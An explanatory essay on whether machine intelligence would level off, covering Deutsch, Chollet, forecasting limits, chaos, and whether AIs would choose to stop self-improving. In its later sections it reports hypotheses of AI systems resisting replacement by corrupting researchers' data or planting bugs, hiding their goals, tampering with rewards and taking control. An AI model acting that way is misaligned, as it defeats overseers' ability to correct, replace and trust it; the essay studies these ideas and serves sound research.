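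In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge called a mind that is merely fast "weakly superhuman" and reserved "strong superhumanity" for something more than a sped-up human mind. He asked readers to imagine a dog's mind running at very high speed. At a million times the normal rate, the dog would live through a thousand years in under nine hours. Vinge asked whether it would gain a single human insight from those thousand years.

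Running a dog's mind faster would presumably never give it human insight. Deutsch can agree, because on his view a dog isn't an explainer and has no useful thinking to speed up. Human thought, by contrast, went from medieval astronomy to general relativity in a thousand years without any redesign of the brain. The dog example therefore shows that there is at least one threshold that speed can't cross, as Deutsch also believes, but it doesn't show whether there is another above us. Vinge added that a dog's mind might do better if someone cleverly rewired it first. It is still an open question whether any rewiring could do the same for people.

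Number systems make a second threshold easier to imagine. Ten digits are enough to write every whole number, but writing a half also requires a sign for fractions. A system can therefore be universal for one kind of thing and still leave others out. Deutsch has not proved that human explanation is free of such gaps. His critics have never produced an example of one, though people with such a gap might be unable to recognise an example.

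AI systems that settle open mathematical problems also fit badly with an all-or-nothing view of understanding. Either these systems can already understand anything, or it is possible to solve a famous problem without being able to explain anything. Deutsch answered an earlier version of this objection when he told Patel that if a trading program makes a fortune, the valuable idea was its inventor's. It is harder to credit the inventor when a machine finds a proof that generations of mathematicians failed to find.

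### A proof ten million lines long

Suppose a machine proves a theorem in ten million lines, and a person with unlimited time and paper checks the proof. Computers have already produced enormous proofs, such as the 2016 solution to the Boolean Pythagorean triples problem, which took up about 200 terabytes. At one line a minute, eight hours a day, every day, checking ten million lines would take 57 years. By the end, the person would know that the theorem is true but might have no idea why.

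A computer program can check a proof without understanding it. The philosopher John Searle made a similar point by imagining a person in a closed room who answers notes in Chinese by following a rulebook, without knowing any Chinese. In the same way, someone with Egan's notebook could work through a superintelligence's program by hand and write down all its answers without understanding them.

This objection works against anyone who equates computing with understanding, but Deutsch doesn't. He told Patel that if the laws of physics contained a function that nobody could calculate, physicists would write it as *f*(*x*) and study its properties. They would be unable to make some predictions but would still understand the law. Likewise, someone who spent 57 years on the proof could do more than check each line. They could notice recurring steps, name them, divide the proof into chapters and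 look for a shorter route. Mathematicians have often shortened and clarified long proofs in this way.

This might not always work, however. Perhaps the best explanation of some theorem has a thousand parts that make sense only when considered together. A person could write them all down but would still have to understand how they fit. Another reader of Egan's interview argued that understanding complex relationships takes enough working memory to model many things at once, and that this is different from carrying out one step after another.

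Deutsch's solution is to enlarge the memory inside the head, and he expects add-ons for the brain. Critics reply that the enlarged mind would be doing the understanding, and might be unable to pass on what it had learned to the person without the extra memory. Similarly, an engineer can't explain semiconductor physics to a five-year-old, even if the child can learn each of the rules for manipulating the symbols. Deutsch could answer that the engineer was once five, and that we don't think growing up turns a child into a different kind of being.

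I find this the best defence of his view, but it changes what the view means.

The claim that people can understand anything becomes the claim that they can turn into something that can, which is little help to people who haven't had the upgrade.

### Equals who could still lose

If Deutsch is right, the kinds of thought machines can have will level off at the human level. But his argument doesn't limit how fast they think, how many there are or how well they work together. A large and fast enough group of such machines would still be a superintelligence by the benchmark of Genewein and colleagues.

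Some of Deutsch's supporters find the view reassuring. One of them, commenting on a blog post by the mathematician Olle Häggström, quoted an argument that a computer a thousand times as powerful as a brain would be very roughly as good as a thousand people working on a problem. But a thousand people who share one aim can do much that one person can't, and the argument sets no limit on how many people a computer could match.

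Häggström (2022), in *Scott Aaronson on AI safety*, replied that if being a universal explainer protected people from an army of robots, it would also protect him from losing at chess to Magnus Carlsen. The supporter objected that Deutsch had never said humanity couldn't be wiped out. Deutsch does accept that minds of the same kind can differ greatly in power. In his 2012 essay, he wrote that one exceptionally creative person can be thousands of times as productive as most people, and can do enormous harm. But he wrote in his book that people and AIs will always be equal "in every important sense", and Häggström thinks military power is an important sense.

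A commenter in the online discussion *Greg Egan and the Incomprehensible* described a view that people could understand anything a machine understands, given enough time. On this view, machines would be people's equals if slowed down, but at full speed they would still crush them. The commenter credited the view first to Egan and later to the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, and added that most people can't follow one Einstein working at normal speed, let alone thousands working a thousand times faster.

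The Industrial Revolution is a milder case. It gave some countries steamships and machine guns while others had neither, although human brains were the same everywhere. The people who lost the wars that followed could understand a machine gun, but they didn't have time to build their own.

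## The view that better thinking soon stops paying

Deutsch argues that there is a limit to the kinds of thought a mind can have. Other writers accept that machines could think better than people, but expect the improvement to bring little benefit. For example, even the cleverest person can't predict coin tosses, and adding up a restaurant bill doesn't require exceptional intelligence.

People often group three different claims under this view, and any one of them could be true while the other two are false. The AI researcher François Chollet thinks people already learn from experience almost as well as anything could. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think chance plays such a large part in many tasks that trained people make few avoidable errors. The investor Clifford Sosin argues that small gaps in anyone's knowledge of a complex system grow until prediction fails.

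### Making a ball rounder

Chollet made his claim in a series of posts in March 2026, which the economist Noah Smith quotes in an essay that Asia Times republished. Chollet objects to the idea of a future AI with an IQ of 10,000 because it treats intelligence like the height of a tower, which builders can always increase. He compares intelligence instead to the roundness of a ball. Sanding a rough ball makes it much rounder at first, but once it is almost a perfect sphere, there is hardly anything left to sand off.

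The comparison relies on a definition from *On the measure of intelligence* (Chollet, 2019), which treats intelligence as the efficiency with which a system turns experience into skill at unfamiliar tasks. If two students start out equally ignorant and pass the same exam, one after ten lessons and the other after a hundred, the first is more intelligent in this sense. This efficiency can have a maximum, because data contain a limited amount of information and no learner can extract more than that.

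Suppose a person needs twelve examples to learn a new kind of puzzle. If the best possible learner would need ten, no machine could cut the number by more than a sixth. If it would need only two, a machine could do much better than the person. Chollet concedes that even clever individuals are not quite at the optimum, and nobody has measured how far they are from it.

One piece of evidence in Chollet's favour is a test he designed, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC). The test-taker sees a few coloured grids before and after some change, and has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. People score about 85%, according to Towell's *Intelligence is a Shape, Not a Scalar*, a blog post that mostly disagrees with Chollet. But people invented these puzzles for other people to solve, and would never have included a rule that involved fifty interacting features. People also come to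 ARC with years of experience of shapes and objects, and with brains that evolution adapted to a world of objects. Chollet's own definition of intelligence gives a learner less credit for skill that comes from what it already knew.

His complaint about towers resembles Kelly's objection to a single scale of intelligence. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (Chilson and Schwitzgebel, 2026) also rejects such a scale. Rejecting it doesn't settle how far a mind could surpass people at any particular task.

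### The best possible learner

Chollet is on firm ground when he says that an optimum exists. Hutter and Legg's measure of intelligence, usually called the Legg–Hutter score, has a known maximum. It is a sum:

Σ 2^(−*K*(*e*)) × *V*(*e*)

Here *e* is an environment, meaning a world that a computer could simulate, including its rewards. The sum runs over all such environments. *V*(*e*) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, scaled between 0 and 1. *K*(*e*) is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces the environment. An environment whose shortest program is 10 bits long therefore counts about a thousand times as much as one whose shortest program is 20 bits long.

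AIXI, the agent with the highest possible score, starts with every computable hypothesis about its surroundings and gives simpler ones more weight by the same rule. After each observation, it lowers the weight of the hypotheses that predicted something else. It then picks the action with the highest expected reward across the remaining hypotheses.

If a lamp has flashed red and green in turn a thousand times, one hypothesis, with a 10-bit program, is that it will alternate forever. Another, with a 30-bit program, is that it will alternate a thousand times and then go dark. AIXI gives the first hypothesis about a million times the weight of the second, so it predicts another flash. If the lamp goes dark instead, the first hypothesis is ruled out and AIXI switches to the second at once.

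A specialist can get more reward than AIXI in its own environment. But Genewein and colleagues explain that no agent gets more on the weighted average across environments, and that AIXI's way of predicting makes the fewest mistakes on that average. So there is a most efficient way to turn experience into predictions, much as Chollet supposes.

No computer can run AIXI, because doing so would require working out what every possible program does, and Turing proved that no general method can tell whether an arbitrary program will ever finish. Real systems can only approximate it, for example by testing more hypotheses for longer. Testing every program up to a given length has steeply diminishing returns, because each extra bit of length doubles the number of programs, so ten extra bits mean about a thousand times the work. More efficient approximations exist, and researchers are still looking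 for better ones.

This theory doesn't imply that people are near the top. Nobody can calculate a person's score, and a machine could be far above every human and still far below AIXI. It would also be hard to compare people with AIXI fairly, because AIXI starts with no knowledge of its particular world, while a person starts with a brain adapted by evolution to this one. For the same reason, Genewein and colleagues would compare a trained AI system only with a version of AIXI that had seen the same training data.

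Towell doubts that a universal optimum makes sense. He cites the "no free lunch" theorems, which show that no method beats any other when all possible problems count equally. He thinks people are close to optimal only for problems like those their ancestors faced, such as keeping track of a few companions or planning a few steps ahead. The theorems don't rule out AIXI, because the Legg–Hutter score doesn't count all problems equally, but a weaker objection remains. The length of the shortest program depends on the programming language, so the best learner under one measure of simplicity may be slow under another. Genewein and colleagues warn that the choice of language may matter in practice.

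### What the ratio leaves out

Chollet's ratio does not include speed, working memory or recall. He grants that machines will have far more of all three, but thinks people can mostly get the same benefits from external tools. The ratio also leaves out copying, so a large group of fast machines could still be superintelligent, as it could if Deutsch is right. Chollet must be right about the tools for his ratio to imply a plateau in what machines can do.

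Towell thinks this is the weakest part of the case, because a notebook adds storage but doesn't let its owner consider more things at once. His example is AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind program that predicts the shapes of proteins. A protein's shape depends on how large numbers of amino acids affect one another at the same time. Biologists worked on the problem for decades with notebooks and supercomputers without solving it.

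Chollet could reply that AlphaFold is a human tool because people built it. Narayanan and Kapoor go further in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They see no useful sense in which AI is more intelligent than people who have its help. Genewein and colleagues point out that if every machine counts as a human tool, people can reach any level of intelligence by building a superintelligence and asking it for the answer. The comparison also reveals little about whether the person or the machine does the thinking. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that a chess player with a modern program can hardly do better than play whatever it recommends.

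Smith suspects that many parts of the world follow what he calls "cloud laws", regularities that a machine could use but that are too complicated for a person to grasp or explain. Linguists spent decades looking for simple rules behind human communication and made little progress, and then language models learned to write fluently without such rules. If economies or turbulent air follow cloud laws, Smith says, Chollet is wrong to think that groups of people with older tools could keep up with machines, because people have to break every idea into pieces small enough to tell each other. Few cases have been confirmed so far, though, and some of the systems Smith mentions may have no usable pattern.

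Smith still thinks Chollet may be right about individual intelligence. He once suggested that AI would become better at mathematics than Terence Tao, perhaps the greatest living mathematician, but never much better than a thoughtful person at choosing a restaurant or a film. The modest economic effects of AI so far fit this idea, although slow adoption could also explain them.

### Error that no reasoner can remove

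Restaurants and films may be hard for any reasoner to predict. Even a perfect reasoner can make a wrong prediction when the outcome is partly random or depends on something nobody has measured. This remaining error is called irreducible error.

Suppose an election candidate has a true 70% chance of winning. Forecasters often grade themselves with the Brier score, which is the square of the gap between the forecast and the outcome. A win counts as 1 and a loss as 0, and lower scores are better. A perfect forecaster says 70%. If the candidate wins, the gap is 0.3 and the score is 0.09. If the candidate loses, the gap is 0.7 and the score is 0.49. The expected score is 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49, or 0.21. Someone who knows nothing and says 50% always scores 0.25. If trained people average 0.23 on such questions, even the best possible machine can improve on them by only 0.02.

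Narayanan and Kapoor think that better thinking soon stops helping in many important tasks. They predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting political events, particularly when the people work in teams with simple software. They predict the same for persuading people to act against their own interests. In their view, machines beat people at chess because chess rewards speed, which matters little in most work. Where speed does matter, as in controlling a nuclear reactor, people build narrow automatic systems for the fast parts.

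Narayanan and Kapoor nevertheless expect AI capabilities to keep increasing indefinitely. They predict only that more capability will stop making a difference on some of the tasks people worry about most.

An improvement of 0.02 can matter more than it seems to. When the true chance is 70%, any other forecast adds the square of its distance from 70% to the expected score, so a person who scores 0.23 rather than the ideal 0.21 is off by about 14 percentage points and might forecast 56%. If a betting market were also at 56%, a ticket that paid a dollar on a win would cost 56 cents. Someone who knew the true chance would expect to make 14 cents on each ticket, a return of 25%.

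Writers disagree about how much room there is above the best human forecasters. The researcher Daniel Reeves co-wrote a 2010 study in which prediction markets beat simple statistical models by only about 3% for sports and 6% for cinema takings, and he suspects that little predictable variation is left. The blogger Scott Alexander replies in *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* that sports leagues deliberately keep results uncertain, using salary caps and draft systems to even out the teams, because people wouldn't watch a sport with predictable winners. Professional forecasters, working mostly on political questions, improve on a 50% guess by about three times as much as the markets did in sport.

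Alexander then estimates how much the best possible AI might add. He imagines a prediction market that stands at 50% on something that will in fact happen, and asks how much higher such an AI's forecast would be. It would be 54% if the AI improved on people by as much as markets improved on simple models, 56% if it improved on them by as much as the best forecasting team improved on ordinary professionals, and 62% if its lead matched that of chess programs over grandmasters. He admits that these figures rest on loose analogies and rough conversions between scales. They suggest a ceiling that is near but still worth reaching. According to *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, the best programs and the best people were about level in mid-2026, which is consistent with a ceiling at the human level but also with programs on their way past it. *AI is Not Normal Technology* argues that events have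 already refuted, or soon will refute, some of Narayanan and Kapoor's predictions.

The case for a ceiling on persuasion is weaker, because nobody has measured an irreducible error for it. Researchers have tested whether AI can talk people into giving a £20 bonus to charity, but Narayanan and Kapoor reasonably say that this is little evidence about whether it could talk them into dangerous acts. Fraudsters already talk some people out of their life savings, so the ceiling can't be low for everyone.

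A more general reply is that much of the error called irreducible could be reduced with more information. Even the cleverest doctor will misdiagnose some cases of appendicitis if they can only press on the patient's stomach, but a scan would reveal many of those cases. Similarly, 70% may be the best estimate of the candidate's chance that anyone can make from the polls, while someone who had interviewed every voter might say 95%.

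In the passage that Smith quotes, Sosin answers that a smarter reasoner fills the gaps between known facts but "doesn't produce new facts". To get those, somebody still has to build the scanner or knock on the doors. Genewein and colleagues likewise count real time among the basic limits on a superintelligence, because experiments on living things and economies can't be rushed. This limits how fast a clever mind can learn, but such a mind can also choose better experiments, just as a detective who knows which three people to interview will solve the case sooner than one who has to interview the whole town.

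### Twenty more days

More data helps much less in a chaotic system, where tiny differences in the starting state grow exponentially. Two pinballs launched with almost the same force soon hit different bumpers. Weather forecasts are fairly good for a few days, but after about ten days they are no better than the historical average for the time of year.

Suppose errors in a forecast double every two days, and that meteorologists learn to measure the atmosphere 1,000 times more precisely. Ten doublings multiply an error by 1,024, so their forecasts would stay accurate for only about 20 days longer. A further thousandfold improvement would add another 20 days. If the meteorologists went from measurements accurate to a kilometre to measurements accurate to the width of an atom, they would gain less than three months. The real gain would be smaller still, because small errors in the atmosphere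 grow faster than large ones. Quantum physics also limits how precisely anyone, however intelligent, can measure an atom.

This is the most solid of the three arguments, because it follows from the mathematics of the system and would apply to any mind. Sosin thinks it covers most things that matter, with the exception of coding, mathematics and most office work, because the universe consists largely of complex systems. If human brains are chaotic in the relevant way, even a superintelligence couldn't foresee what a particular person will do next month, which would make it harder to manipulate people over long periods. But averages often remain predictable in chaotic systems. Nobody can say whether it will rain in Paris on a given day ten years from now, but July will almost certainly be warmer than January. A better mind might find more such regularities.

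### Steering instead of predicting

People rarely need to know exactly what a chaotic system will do. Farmers who can't forecast hail build greenhouses, and a cyclist who can't predict which way an unattended bicycle would fall can keep it upright with constant small corrections. *Complexity no Bar to AI*, an essay by the pseudonymous writer Gwern, cites the mathematician John von Neumann's maxim that we shall predict stable processes and control unstable ones.

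Sensitivity to small changes can even make a system easier to control. In the 1980s NASA engineers used very little fuel to send the space probe ISEE-3 to a comet, because small pushes had large effects on its path through the combined gravity of the Earth and the Moon. They could do this because they knew the probe's position well and could keep correcting its course.

Without such corrections, steering fails for the same reason as prediction. Other people may also be trying to steer the same system. A government that wants to calm a currency market faces thousands of traders who react to every move, some of whom profit from being unpredictable. Chaos therefore limits what a mind can achieve from a distance or against opponents, but much less than the forecast of 20 days suggests.

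### Problems that grow faster than computers

Some problems, such as the travelling salesman problem, are hard even when every fact is known. If each extra town doubles the work, a computer a million times faster can handle only about 20 more towns in the same time. Critics of the idea of superintelligence argue that most important problems are like this, so a vastly better mind would solve only slightly larger problems and gain little from doing so.

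This argument's main flaw is that the theorems usually concern exact answers in the worst case. Gwern points out that programs have found exact shortest routes through as many as 85,900 places. In 2007, a program found a route through 1,904,711 cities around the world that was within 0.05% of the shortest possible length, a difference that wouldn't matter to a delivery company. Genewein and colleagues agree that good approximate solutions often need far less computing than the worst-case limits suggest.

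One can also often change the problem. A warehouse robot may be worse than a person at finding its way around, but its owners can put barcodes on the floor. The theorems also apply to brains as much as to computers, so they can't show which will do better. Nathan Myhrvold, formerly Microsoft's chief technology officer, once found it reassuring that some mathematical problems will always be hard for computers. Gwern replies that chess and Go are hard in this sense and that machines already beat people at both. AI has since settled open problems in mathematics as well.

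### Small edges

Even if the critics are right that a better mind gains only a little on each decision, the gains may add up. A player who wins 55% of games against an opponent would win about 84% of 101-game matches and more than 99.9% of 1,001-game matches. An investor who earns 6% a year instead of 5% has about 60% more money after fifty years.

Gwern argues that competition makes such small advantages even more valuable. A horse that wins by a nose takes the whole prize, and a delivery firm that plans its routes 1% or 2% better than its rivals may double its profit if its profit margin is only 1% or 2%. A low limit on the accuracy of each forecast is therefore weak evidence that superintelligence would change little, since a machine can make thousands of forecasts a day.

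Small advantages add up only over many similar decisions, and only if no single loss is catastrophic. A government faces a particular nuclear crisis only once. Rivals may also copy whatever gave the winner an advantage, or use equally good machines. A mind that was slightly better at everything would probably do very well in finance and logistics, but it could still be wrong about the decision that mattered most.

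### Thinking without end

Kaarel Hänni, who works on AI alignment, takes the opposite view to Chollet in *thinking (ever better) will continue*, arguing that there are always better ways to think. He rejects the idea that a civilisation would first become as intelligent as possible and then spend the rest of its history enjoying the results. Mathematics shows no sign of running out of interesting problems, and he regards how to think as another endless problem. He considers learning something new and improving one's own mind to be nearly the same activity. On this view, even a superintelligent mind could keep improving.

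Hänni allows that an asteroid or the heat death of the universe could end thinking, and that a burst of growth might give way to a long period of slower growth. But he suspects that the end is more than ten billion years away at the rate people were thinking in 2024.

His point about mathematics has some support from logic. Kurt Gödel proved that any consistent set of axioms rich enough for arithmetic leaves some statements undecided. But an endless supply of problems doesn't require ever greater intelligence.

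Hänni and Chollet could also both be right. Suppose a perfect learner scores 1, and each new way of thinking closes half of the remaining gap, so that a mind goes from 0.5 to 0.75, then 0.875 and so on. There is always a better way to think, and the mind never reaches 1, but after ten steps it has less than a thousandth of the scale left to gain. Whether those last improvements are worth making depends on the mind's aims. They might be enough to win a race between near-equals, but a mind whose aims are easy to satisfy might not bother with them.

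## The view that a capable mind might choose to stop

A machine with modest aims might stop improving long before it reached any limit set by physics or mathematics, because it would have no reason to go further. The standard view in the field is that this is unlikely, since almost any aim gives a mind some reason to become more capable.

### Why almost any goal seems to call for more ability

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued for the standard view at a conference in 2008. In the transcript, *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), he describes a robot whose overriding goal is to play chess. If the robot makes its program more efficient or finds a way to learn faster, it will play better in every later game, so it has a strong reason to look for such improvements. The same applies to a machine whose goal is to cure diseases or collect stamps.

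Omohundro doubts that anyone could stop a robot from improving itself by making it dislike changing its own code. The robot might build a second machine to do the forbidden calculations, or add a new layer of software on top of its existing code and improve that instead.

In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) argues that agents with very different final goals would share several instrumental goals, including survival, resources, better technology and greater intelligence. An agent wants these because they help it achieve its other goals.

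Bostrom attaches several exceptions to the claim about intelligence. An agent with reliable expert advisers may not need to be clever itself. Learning takes time and effort, which can outweigh its benefits. Some agents may prefer not to know certain things. People with slightly inconsistent beliefs about probability could lose money to a shrewd bookmaker, but if they never bet, they have little reason to fix the problem. In an extreme case, the sea squirt larva swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently and then digests part of its own brain.

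Bostrom is most confident that an agent would value greater intelligence very highly when its goals are nearly unlimited and it could become the first superintelligence, because being first might let it shape the whole future. The standard argument is therefore strong for a robot that wants to win as many chess games as possible and could get ahead of every rival, but much weaker for one that wants to win a single game this afternoon.

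### A hundred paperclips

A satiable goal is one that an agent can fully meet with limited resources. Suppose a machine's only goal is to have exactly 100 paperclips. It scores 1 if it ends up with 100 and 0 if it doesn't, and it does whatever makes its expected score highest. It makes the paperclips, counts them and assigns a 99% probability to having the right number.

Bostrom argues that a machine whose only goal is to make 32 paperclips would keep checking its count, and keep acquiring resources to check with, as long as checking had no downside. If the machine has a 99% chance of having succeeded, a recount that catches 99% of mistakes and lets it correct them raises that chance to 99.99%. A second recount raises it to 99.9999%. Each recount adds about a hundredth as much as the one before, but it always adds something, and the machine has no other goal to pursue instead. A more intelligent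 machine would also think of more ways its count could be wrong, so the machine has a reason to become more intelligent.

Yudkowsky and Soares add a further motive in *Can the AI be satisfied to the point where it just leaves us alone?*, another companion page to their book. A machine that only wants a particular car to be red could still build defences to stop anyone from ever painting it blue. They also expect a real AI to have many goals, and a single insatiable one would be enough to keep it going. People want only so much oxygen, but having enough doesn't stop them wanting other things.

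A small penalty for effort would make the machine stop counting. Suppose each extra count subtracts 0.001 points from its score. The second count adds 0.0099 to its expected score, so it is worth doing. The third would add only 0.000099, so the machine stops. A deadline also helps. If the machine's only goal is to have 100 paperclips on the desk at noon today, nothing it does after noon can affect the result, so a plan to improve itself over several years is useless to it.

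A penalty on a machine's effort has to cover everything the machine causes, including the work of its helpers. In *It's Hard to Get Robust Laziness*, Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a very lazy person who gets the chance to create a hard-working servant. The lazy person would take it, and so would a machine that was penalized for its own effort but not for its helpers'.

Another idea is to tell the machine to stop once the result is good enough. In *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, Stuart Armstrong considers a machine that needs only an expected total of nine paperclips, so it can stop once it is 90% sure that it has made ten. But its rule also allows it to build, or turn into, a machine that makes as many paperclips as possible, because that would meet the target too.

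A mind that accepts anything good enough may sometimes be able to meet its target only by becoming one that always wants more. One of Armstrong's readers imagined a game show contestant with the same target of nine paperclips. If she loses a coin toss, she gets eight. If she wins, the host offers her nine, and if she turns those down, she gets ten. A contestant who accepts anything good enough would take the nine, so before the toss she can expect an average of only 8.5. If she turned herself into someone who always wants more, she would hold out for ten and could expect an average of nine, which meets her target.

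Other readers preferred to build the limit into the goal, so that ten paperclips are worth no more than nine. That takes away the contestant's reason to change, but it brings back the endless counting. To remove the motive completely, a designer would probably need to combine a limited goal, a deadline and a penalty for effort, including the effort of helpers. Such a machine is easy to describe, but Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that current training methods could produce one that stayed restrained as it became smarter, and they doubt that companies would want it. According to *Can we just train AIs to be more passive and docile?*, when systems acted a bit lazy, AI laboratories retrained them to push harder.

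Even without these safeguards, the 100-paperclip machine has a better reason to buy a good camera than to redesign its own mind, because a redesign can go wrong. Once it is 99.9999% sure of success, even a perfect upgrade could raise its chance of success by at most one in a million. An upgrade with a one-in-a-thousand chance of making it want something else and melt down the paperclips would be a bad bet. A machine that wanted as many paperclips as possible would accept even a 99% risk of ending up with none if a successful upgrade would let it make a thousand times as many. A machine with a satiable goal might therefore go on gathering resources for a long time while leaving its own mind alone.

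### The successor problem

In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, the law professor Peter Salib (2024) argues that ambitious machines would worry about upgrades too. People fear very capable machines because nobody knows how to make sure they will share our goals, a difficulty researchers call the alignment problem. A machine that could build a more capable successor, or rewrite itself into one, would face the same problem.

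Giving the successor the same training may not give it the same goals. Suppose people reward a machine for each paperclip it makes. It makes them by bending wire, and comes to care about bending metal. It then trains a successor with the same rewards, but the successor discovers that casting is faster and comes to care about casting. The factory's owner gets more paperclips, but the first machine sees the successor as wasting metal.

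Something similar happened in an experiment. Researchers rewarded an AI for opening chests in a virtual world that always had fewer keys than chests, and it learned to value keys for their own sake. When the researchers moved it to a world with twice as many keys as chests, it still collected all the keys, though half were useless.

Exact copies could also cause trouble. If a machine wants to bend as much metal as possible *itself*, a copy with the same goal would compete with it for metal.

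Salib argues that whether a machine would stop depends on the order in which it gains three abilities: improving itself, seeing the danger of doing so, and solving the alignment problem.

| Order in which the abilities arrive | What the machine does |
|---|---|
| Danger, improvement, alignment | Stays at its original level until it solves alignment |
| Danger, alignment, improvement | Stays at its original level until it has the other two abilities |
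| Improvement, danger, alignment | Improves for a while, then stops at an intermediate level until it solves alignment |
| Improvement, alignment, danger | Improves without a pause |
| Alignment first, then the other two in either order | Improves as soon as it can |

Salib thinks the order in the top row is by far the most likely. Most people can understand why a powerful machine with different goals would be dangerous, only a few can improve on the best AI systems, and nobody has solved alignment. He therefore predicts a plateau at roughly the human level, at least if the machines get to decide. If he is right, they would stop near that level because a mind there could see the danger and build a successor but couldn't yet make one safe.

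Salib wrote the first version of his paper in May 2023, when AI systems were not yet very good at AI research. In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer (2026) describes asking a more recent system to train as large a language model as it could from scratch. It did so without further help, and when he asked it to improve the result, it began with apparent enthusiasm. This is only weak evidence against Salib, because the new model was far too weak to threaten the system that trained it, and today's systems may not have lasting goals that a successor could undermine. But Salib relies partly on GPT-4's ability to explain the danger in 2023, and a system that can explain a danger may still do the work when asked.

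### Ways round the problem

Readers of a shorter version of Salib's paper pointed out that a machine can become more capable without building a different mind. It could install faster processors and more memory, or connect itself to a calculator and a search engine. It could also run short-lived copies of itself that delete themselves before their goals can drift.

Salib agrees that some of these changes are less risky, but thinks they are also less likely to transform what a machine can do. He adds that a very large increase in speed might itself change a mind's priorities. For example, a mind that had to wait days for every human answer might soon lose interest in people.

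Even so, most of the known advantages of digital minds are that they can run faster and in greater numbers. If those are the safe improvements, a machine that fears a successor might limit improvements to the quality of its thinking while its total output keeps growing for a long time.

Another reader suggested that a machine could change itself in small steps and keep a backup. Salib replied that a machine whose goals had changed would want to keep its new goals, so it would not restore the old version. An unchanged copy could be in charge of the backup, but it would have to control a machine smarter than itself.

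Some goals should be easier to pass on than others. Bostrom thinks it would be easier to build a machine whose only goal is to calculate the digits of pi than one with human-like values, and this should also be true when the builder is a machine. The pi goal fits on one line, and anyone can check the digits. But Salib doesn't think anyone can write down the goals of machines trained with current methods. Any goals they have are spread across billions of numbers that nobody can yet interpret, and the machines may be no better at interpreting them than we are.

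A machine might also solve the alignment problem. In *Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that an AI built with today's methods could figure out how to build a much more comprehensible kind of AI, one that can understand itself. Salib accepts that his plateau would then end, since he predicts only that machines would wait for a solution.

The most practical objection is that machines may not get to decide. Salib concedes that people could keep building more capable systems whatever the existing ones want. He suggests that the machines might resist by corrupting researchers' data or adding bugs to their code, and that they would have an extra reason to, because people tend to switch off old models when better ones arrive. But they would have to do this without being noticed, and if they failed, their reluctance would make little difference to where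 growth ended.

### Why a successor is hard to trust

Part of the difficulty is logical. A machine might do only what it can prove to be safe, and want to hand over to a cleverer successor with the same rule. It can't check the successor's proofs one by one in advance, because the successor will find proofs that the machine could never have found. So it has to prove beforehand that anything the successor proves will be true.

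If both machines use the same axioms, the first would have to prove that its own reasoning is sound. A theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955 rules this out. In a system of axioms rich enough for arithmetic, one can prove "if this statement is provable, then it is true" only for statements that one can already prove. A system that could prove this for every statement could therefore prove every statement, including that 0 equals 1. The online guide *Tiling agents* calls this the Löbian obstacle. As *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) points out, a machine considering rewriting itself can't even prove that its current reasoning is sound. The machine could prove the soundness of a successor with weaker axioms, but then each generation could prove less than the one before.

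This obstacle has partial solutions. *Paradoxes of rational agency* describes two ways to arrange an endless series of machines so that each can justify starting the next, without their ability to prove things ever falling below a fixed level. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) considers machines that weigh probabilities instead of requiring proof. The obstacle doesn't apply to these machines, and the paper sketches conditions under which their properties would survive from one generation to the next.

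Testing a successor also has limits. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) proves that no checking program can approve every real improvement and reject everything else. Suppose the current program outputs 0, and an upgrade counts as an improvement if it outputs 1. An upgrade could run the checker on itself, then output 0 if the checker approves it and 1 if the checker rejects it, so the checker would be wrong either way.

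Checks work if the test and the number of proposals are both limited, but then they guarantee only a better score on that test. Moser and colleagues construct a series of upgrades in which the test score rises every time while the true quality falls.

None of these results forces a machine to stop. A machine could accept an upgrade without proof that it is good, just as companies appoint chief executives without proof of their honesty. Even a machine that insisted on never accepting a bad upgrade would only have to reject some good ones, though a very cautious machine might reject nearly all of them. The survey *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that researchers have shown how goals can survive self-modification only for idealised agents under particular conditions. It is still an open question how to preserve the goals of today's systems over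 many rounds of change.

### Taking control of the reward

A machine might also lose its reason to improve by finding a shortcut. In one experiment, rats with wires in the pleasure centres of their brains kept pressing a lever that stimulated them and refused food and sex. Omohundro's chess robot could do something similar if its goal were to maximise a number in its memory that records how many games it has won. It could change the number and never play chess again. This shortcut wouldn't work for a robot whose goal is to win actual games, because changing the number wins none.

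Whether such a robot would stop growing depends on the details of its goal. A 64-bit counter has a maximum of about 18 billion billion, which the robot could reach at once. If it also wanted the counter to stay there for as long as possible, it would have the same motive as the machine with the red car, and might want power stations, spare parts and defences. If the number had no maximum, the robot would want ever more memory to store the digits. It would be fully satisfied only if it wanted a limited reward for a limited time.

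*The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences*, by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, suggests that developers satisfy wants like this as long as they don't catch the system misbehaving. For example, some AI systems may care about getting a high score on each task, which is easy to give. A satisfied system may have less reason to misbehave, just as people are less likely to steal food when they aren't hungry. Redwood Research expects that machines vastly more powerful than people would still be likely to take control.

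Developers also have little use for a machine that stops pursuing its tasks. Salib notes that they will tend to discard systems that openly tamper with their rewards early in training. The remaining systems will either have goals other than reward or hide their goals.

### When most stop and a few do not

The same kind of selection could happen without any developers. Suppose a thousand machines start with equal resources, and 999 of them decide they have enough and stop acquiring more. The last one doubles its resources every ten years. After a century it has 1,024 times its starting amount, more than all the others put together. After two centuries it has over 99.9% of all the resources.

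Growth would therefore end at a chosen level only if nearly every mind chose to stop. If each of the thousand machines had a 99% chance of stopping, independently of the others, the chance of all of them stopping would be about one in 23,000. The same argument applies to civilisations that choose to stay small.

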